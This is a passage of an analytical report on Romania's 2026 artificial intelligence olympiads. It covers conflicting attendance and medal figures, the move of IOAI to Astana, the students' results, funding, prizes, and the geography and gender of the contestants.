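The two attendance figures for CEOAI probably count different groups. The uoi.ua report gives 94 contestants from 24 countries, close to 24 full teams of four. The Agerpres release gives more than 90 contestants from over 20 European countries and mentions invited delegations separately. The 94 therefore probably didn't include guests, including the ROAI students.

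The figure of over 200 students from 32 countries comes from a university press release on the opening day, which Agerpres' *Over 200 students from 32 countries participate in Central European Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes. The number of countries looks right, because Babeș-Bolyai University's *Programme* (2026) for the opening ceremony included a parade of 32 delegations. The number of students is harder to explain. A full delegation had four contestants and two leaders, so 32 full delegations plus the eight ROAI students would total 200 people. The university may have counted the leaders as students or added those who took part online.

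The same release lists 27 earlier medals for Romania at IOAI and IAIO combined (2 gold, 10 silver and 15 bronze). Romania won 11 of these in Beijing and Ljubljana, which leaves 16 for the 2024 contests in Burgas and Riyadh. Romania could have sent at most 12 students to those two contests, with two teams in Burgas and one in Riyadh, so the total must count some of them more than once. Burgas had team placings, and the university may have counted a team award as one medal for each member.

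### Why IOAI moved from Abu Dhabi to Astana

IOAI had planned to hold its 2026 olympiad in Abu Dhabi, with the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence as host. On 21 March 2026 the chair of the board, Elena Marinova, announced in a published letter that the olympiad would move (IOAI, 2026). She described the move as a precaution for the contestants' safety, citing "the recent developments in the Middle East" without elaborating. IOAI and the university made the decision jointly.

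The organisers chose Astana for its safety, ease of travel, government support and experienced local team. The Kazakhstan Competitive Programming Federation had recently hosted the international chemistry and biology olympiads and the finals of ICPC, a programming contest for universities. It could also keep the planned dates of 2–8 August. The Times of Central Asia's *Astana Hosts Largest International AI Olympiad to Date* (2026) gives the same account of the move.

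The announcement came nearly four weeks before the ONIA final, and the dates of the olympiad did not change, so the Romanian selection probably went ahead as planned.

### Fourth of how many?

In Astana, David Georgescu, Alexandru Thury-Burileanu and Roland Petrean won gold, Mihnea-Teodor Stoica and Darius-Adrian Dobre won silver, and Iulian Nistor, Daniel-Antoniu Bence-Muk and Matei-Tudor Pop won bronze, Bursa reported. The Romanian team's coordinator, Robert Mihai Colca, said 108 countries and territories took part. *Romania beat far richer nations at the AI Olympiad, winning eight medals* (Stanciuc, 2026) put Romania fourth of the 108 and credited talent more than state support.

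The medal contest was probably smaller than that. Singapore's Ministry of Education (2026) gives 440 participants from 95 countries, and the medal counts fit this number exactly. The organisers awarded 37 gold, 73 silver and 110 bronze medals, according to AlphaGalileo's *Philippines bags silver, bronze medals in int’l AI Olympiad debut* (2026). The total of 220 medals is half of 440, the 110 gold and silver medals are a quarter, and the 37 gold medals are a twelfth, rounded up.

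Higher figures probably include the GAITE contestants. AlphaGalileo's release also mentions 466 competitors from 108 countries and territories, while TÜBİTAK's *A Proud Achievement At The 3rd International Olympiad In Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives 473 students. A Russian report, Новосибирские новости's *Золото в Международной олимпиаде по ИИ завоевали 2 лицеиста из Новосибирска* (2026), states that the Russian team faced 465 students from 105 countries. If that number excludes the eight Russians, the total is also 473.

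The Times of Central Asia reported more than 500 high school students, but it may have misread a wider count. *IOAI 2026* (Safin, 2026) gives a combined total of around 500 participants, mentors and jury members.

Romania was therefore fourth among about 95 countries that competed for medals. The ranking is by golds:

| Place | Country | Gold | Silver | Bronze | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Russia | 7 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
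| 2 | China | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| 3 | Poland | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | Romania | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 6 | Kazakhstan | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

Polskie Radio's *Polish students excel at the international AI Olympics* (2026) reports the Polish results. DKNews.kz's *Kazakhstan Wins Eight Medals at IOAI 2026, Ranks 6th Overall* (2026) reports the Kazakh ones and describes the country standings as unofficial. A country with eight contestants can win at most eight medals, so a ranking by total medals would have put Romania level with Russia, Poland and Kazakhstan.

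Romania rose from seventh place to fourth, though its points increased only from 14 to 16. Most of the rise in rank came from its additional gold medals.

### Do the medals show that the selection works?

The results show that the selections found strong students. If each of the eight had only an even chance of a medal, the probability of all eight winning one would have been (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 256. The probability of this happening in both Beijing and Astana would have been 1 in 65,536.

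But half the field is a fairly low bar for a country with an established selection. In Beijing, 14 countries and territories, with 52 contestants in total, won no medals. The field then grew from 284 to 440 contestants, and the number of golds rose in proportion, from 24 to 37. If most newcomers were weaker than the existing contestants, gold became easier for the strong teams to win. That could explain part of Romania's improvement, though some newcomers were good. All four students on the first Philippine team won medals.

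Team size also affects medal counts. Suppose every student on a team has a 30% chance of gold, independently of the others. A team of eight then has a 45% chance of winning at least three golds, while a team of four has only an 8% chance. In practice the second four students are usually weaker, so the advantage is smaller. The Codeforces table lists Japan's two teams in Beijing separately, and one won four medals while the other won a single bronze.

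If Romania had had only four places in Astana, it might have won anything from three golds and a silver to one silver and three bronzes, depending on which four of the eight students had gone. Only the students' ranking in the ONIA selection could narrow that range.

### What returning medallists add

Roland Petrean, the only Romanian on both teams, won silver in Beijing and gold in Astana. Two more of the Beijing eight, Tudor Morariu and Ștefan-Alexandru Asandei, were selected again, through ROAI, and won silver at CEOAI. At least three of the eight therefore passed a new selection with new tasks a year later. This is modest evidence that the selections reward lasting ability rather than one good performance. The other five may have left school, so their absence means little.

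Petrean's better medal is weak evidence that the training improved, because individual results vary a lot from year to year. Four Kazakh students won medals in both Beijing and Astana. One kept his gold, one dropped from gold to silver and another from gold to bronze. The fourth, Dauzhan Beketov, rose from bronze to gold and placed second in the world. Roman Mielamud of Ukraine came 26th at IAIO in February and won CEOAI in July.

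Dobre and Nistor had steadier results in summer 2026. Dobre won silver at both CEOAI in Cluj-Napoca and IOAI in Astana, and Nistor won silver at CEOAI and bronze at IOAI.

### The students who stayed at home

Burloi finished ahead of Dobre and Nistor at CEOAI, yet they went to IOAI in Astana and he did not, possibly because he never entered ONIA. One contest can't show that he would have beaten them again in August, but his result suggests that Romania had more than eight students who could have won medals at IOAI.

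Students from the two selections can be compared directly only at CEOAI, where the ROAI and ONIA teams competed at the same time. The comparison is not a fair test of the selections themselves, because ONIA's second-choice students may have been competing against ROAI's first choices.

A better test would give the same tasks to the students who just missed the team. The organisers could ask everyone in the squad to solve the IOAI tasks under contest conditions before the solutions come out, or enter the next students in the ranking in CEOAI's unofficial online contest. If students ranked ninth to sixteenth regularly did as well as those ranked fifth to eighth, the last places on the team would be largely a matter of luck, whereas clearly lower scores would mean the cutoff was roughly right.

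## Who pays for the olympiad, and whom does it reach?

Public institutions supply most of the people and venues for Romania's AI olympiads. The money comes from public and private sources, and nobody has published full accounts. The Nitro Association paid for the team that went to IAIO in February 2026, and the education ministry backed the team that went to IOAI in August. Students on the two teams came from schools in nine cities, but there are no figures on where all the entrants live or how many are girls.

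### What the ministry pays for in an official olympiad

If ONIA was the official AI olympiad in 2026, its funding should have followed the general rules of Ministerul Educației și Cercetării. Under these rules, a national commission at the ministry draws up a budget for the national competitions and for sending Romania's teams abroad, then requests the money from the ministry's finance department.

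At a national final, the ministry contributes a set amount towards meals, accommodation and organising costs for students and accompanying teachers. The host institution can add its own money, and outside partners may sponsor the event. School inspectorates, the ministry's county offices, run the earlier rounds with centres of excellence, which give extra lessons to gifted students.

The rules also allow training periods for the squads. In an earlier draft on funding, Ministerul Educației (2024) included central training camps and said that the ministry organises and finances participation in international contests. That text was only a draft and predates Romania's first government-backed AI olympiad. The ministry can approve a competition without funding it, so the rules alone don't prove that it paid for a particular camp or flight.

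Less is known about the finances of ROAI. State schools may not host contests that charge students or parents, according to Tribuna Învățământului's *Ministerul Educației și Cercetării a publicat lista și calendarele de desfășurare*. The organisers therefore could not have charged students for a camp at Tudor Vianu, a state school, but it is unclear who covered the costs.

### Who paid for the teams?

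Nitro paid the IAIO team's participation fees and travel in full, according to the University of Bucharest. Tribuna Învățământului also reported that the association organised and financed the trip. The staff came from public universities. Carla Crivoi and Miruna Zăvelcă of the University of Bucharest led the delegation, and Chris Luntraru, a doctoral student at Politehnica, served on the contest's technical committee. Crivoi and Luntraru also won three-year seats on IAIO committees.

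The main source of information on the IOAI team is a press release by the West University of Timișoara, which Agerpres published. It lists the ministry, UPIR (the computer science teachers' union) and HRIA as the team's supporters. The two main coaches were Robert Mihai Colca, a doctoral student at the Timișoara university, and Mihai Nan, who teaches at Politehnica. They also managed the delegation and dealt with the organisers in Astana.

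The release does not define "support", which could have meant money, training, paperwork or all three. It is also unclear whether the coaches were paid for this work.

IOAI charges a participation fee, but can waive it or help with travel for selected countries. IOAI's *Financial Aid 2026* limits this aid to one team of up to four students and a leader. Even if Romania had received it, its other four students in Astana would have needed other funding.

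| Part of the system | Hosts and staff | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| ONIA final, April 2026 | Politehnica, HRIA and the ministry | Ministry awarded the prizes; other costs unconfirmed |
| ROAI rounds, 2026 | Nitro, universities and partner schools | Unconfirmed |
| IAIO team, February 2026 | University of Bucharest and Politehnica staff | Nitro |
| CEOAI, July 2026 | Babeș-Bolyai University, the ministry and Nitro | Unconfirmed |
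| IOAI team, August 2026 | Coaches from Politehnica and the West University of Timișoara | Support from the ministry, UPIR and HRIA; amounts unconfirmed |

### Did the state have little to do with the IOAI result?

Stanciuc wrote in The Next Web that the most telling thing about the eight medals in Astana was "how little the state had to do with it". The headline credited the medals to "talent alone".

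The article's evidence is about Romania's wider technology policy. Romania spends well under 1% of GDP on research and development, against an EU average above 2%. It has an AI strategy for 2024–27, but officials shelved ION, its "AI adviser", after the government changed. Political turmoil has also endangered a proposed AI factory worth up to €8 billion.

None of this shows who trained or paid for the team. Sending eight students abroad costs very little compared with a national research budget, so a country can neglect research and still run a good olympiad.

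The team itself, by contrast, seems to have had close ties to public institutions. The ministry supported it, and both main coaches came from public universities. One of those universities, Politehnica, also hosted the ONIA final, where the ministry awarded the prizes. Five of the eight medallists attended "national colleges", a title normally held by established state high schools.

This evidence is limited too, because the Timișoara university was publicising its own doctoral student's success, and the report in Bursa relies on the same press release, so it is not independent confirmation. A list from Ministerul Educației și Cercetării also gives Stanciuc a little support, since it names 11 world contests that the ministry funds and IOAI is not among them. But the ministry drew up the list to show which contests can replace a written exam in the 2026 baccalaureate, the school-leaving examination,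 so it may fund others.

The claim that the state had little to do with the result is therefore wrong if "the state" includes public universities and schools. The ministry may still have spent little on the team, and the team's travel budget would show whether it did.

Stanciuc's argument fits the IAIO team better, because a private association paid for the whole trip. But public universities hosted the selection and supplied the team's leaders. Romania's foreign minister, Oana Țoiu, met the students at the embassy in Ljubljana and said they had told her that their teachers' contribution mattered.

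### What do winners gain?

At the national final of an official olympiad, the ministry awards a first, second and third prize in each grade. It can also give honourable mentions to up to 15% of the participants, rounded up. In a grade with 35 finalists, that would mean three prizes and up to six mentions. Universities, professional associations and sponsors can add special prizes.

Winners can also receive money. Local authorities set and pay the rewards for the county round, while the ministry pays those for the national and international stages. For international prizes, the minister approves a list of the students, teachers and schools to reward. The amounts depend on other legislation, and it is unclear what the 2026 AI medallists received. Successful contestants may also get free trips and places at holiday camps.

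An AI medal is worth less than an informatics medal in the baccalaureate. The 2026 baccalaureate exemption list includes the International Olympiad in Informatics and several regional programming contests, but no AI olympiad. One of the listed contests, INFO(1)CUP, is not funded by the ministry, so a lack of ministry money can't be the only reason for leaving out the AI contests. They may be too new, or the ministry may see no written exam that they could replace.

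The prize rules include no university place or scholarship for winners. Any advantage in admissions would depend on each university's own rules, and it is unclear how many Romanian faculties give credit for an AI medal.

### Where do the contestants come from?

The best evidence on geography comes from the schools of the 12 students who went to IAIO and IOAI in 2026.

| City | IAIO, February | IOAI, August |
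|---|---|---|
| Cluj-Napoca | 0 | 3 |
| Constanța | 1 | 1 |
| Brașov | 1 | 0 |
| Bucharest | 0 | 1 |
| Focșani | 1 | 0 |
| Oradea | 1 | 0 |
| Râmnicu Vâlcea | 0 | 1 |
| Timișoara | 0 | 1 |
| Zalău | 0 | 1 |

The 12 places were spread widely, and only one went to a school in the capital. No single school dominated either, since the three students from Cluj-Napoca attended three different schools.

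Every student on the two teams attended a school in Bucharest or a county capital, although some may have lived in villages or small towns. The organisers would need to publish entries by school to show whether rural students enter and lose or never enter.

Living near a university that works on AI may help. Five of the eight IOAI medallists went to school in Bucharest, Cluj-Napoca or Timișoara, all cities with universities in HRIA. None of the four IAIO contestants went to school in a city with an HRIA university. The numbers are too small to show an advantage, and large cities would produce more contestants in any case.

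Four of the 12 students attended specialist schools with "informatics" or "computer science" in their names, and the other eight attended more general high schools.

The total number of entrants is a poor measure of the olympiads' reach. ROAI's local round had 534 registrations, an average of about 11 for each county and Bucharest sector. No breakdown by county exists for either olympiad, so some counties may have had dozens of entrants and others none.

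### How many girls take part?

Neither olympiad has published figures by sex, so the share of girls in each round is unknown. All 12 students on the two teams were boys, judging by their first names. Girls do compete, and Lorena Danțoș won a silver medal in 2025.

That makes it impossible to tell at which stage the gap begins. Organisers need to recruit more girls if few enter the first round, but if many enter and leave before the final, the causes are more likely to be preparation or the selection itself.

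Women are more visible among the leaders. Adina Florea chairs ONIA's scientific committee, and Romania was the only country at IAIO with two women leading its delegation. The ministry also funds teams for European girls' olympiads in mathematics and informatics, but its 2026 exemption list has no equivalent for AI.

### Computers, teachers and other barriers

An official olympiad may not charge students or make them buy equipment, but students still need a computer to practise on at home. A basic laptop is enough for the early topics, but training neural networks is much faster on a graphics processor, which many families do not own. Free online services can partly make up for this if students have a good internet connection.

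Romania ranked 11th of 153 countries for internet speed in July 2025, according to Păun, Păiș and colleagues (2026) in *Developing institutions, software, hardware and teaching for a strong future*. They also cite a survey in which 66% of young Romanian adults had used AI applications in the past year, the highest share in the EU. These national figures may hide poor access in some villages, and using a chatbot is very different from training a model. Stanciuc cites a European Commission assessment that found basic digital skills in Romania were low.

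A teacher who knows machine learning is probably harder to find than a computer. The general rules let teachers run extra lessons at schools and centres of excellence, but those lessons only help if somebody there knows the subject. Since most of this material is new to Romanian schools, students in cities with AI researchers have an advantage.

Some rules widen access. Students from national minorities who studied the contest subject in their own language can ask for translated tasks and answer in that language. Students who have qualified for two official contests that overlap can ask the national commission to find a solution, which could help those who also compete in informatics or mathematics.

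Students in hospital or home schooling can ask to sit a test where they are, but only in competitions that consist entirely of written tests. This right may therefore not apply to a contest in which students train models on a computer.

### Former contestants as teachers

Former contestants can help make up for the shortage of teachers. The general rules allow past olympiad students with outstanding results to join the central commission of a national olympiad, whose members write and mark the tasks. Former contestants know from experience which problems are interesting and which instructions are confusing.

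Other olympiad students organised the RAISE conference for beginners on 17 October 2026. Tătaru reported that they wanted to offer the event they would have liked when they were starting out. The programme began with the basics of machine learning and went on to the inner workings of an AI model, language models in software engineering, and computer vision. The day was to end with the RAISE Cup, a contest of practical problems to solve on the spot.

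Politehnica, its PRECIS research centre and the education company Youni were partners, with support from Youni4Youth and Stera Chemicals. Attendance figures are not available. A one-day event in Bucharest is hard to reach from much of the country, so the organisers' year-round Discord community may matter more to a student whose school has no AI teacher.

### Research spending, strategy and emigration

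Romanian institutions present the olympiad as part of national AI policy. In the speech HRIA published after the ONIA final, Florea called HRIA's involvement "a direct investment in the future of Romanian artificial intelligence". The rector of the West University of Timișoara, Marilen Gabriel Pirtea, linked the Astana medals to the university's AI degrees and doctoral research. Colca's coaching is a real link between them, but it doesn't show that the degrees themselves improved the team.

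Păun and colleagues describe the national strategy as a long-term plan that starts with education, then builds research infrastructure, and finally funds research projects. They work at Romanian public institutions and are more optimistic than Stanciuc. They do not mention the olympiad, so their account is not evidence that the strategy produced the medals.

Stanciuc raises the more practical concern that Romania trains many information technology graduates but has trouble keeping them. If medallists also leave, the country may gain less from training them than the institutions hope. No data exist on where Romania's AI medallists study or work. The first international contests were in 2024, so even a student who finished school that summer would normally still be at university in December 2026.
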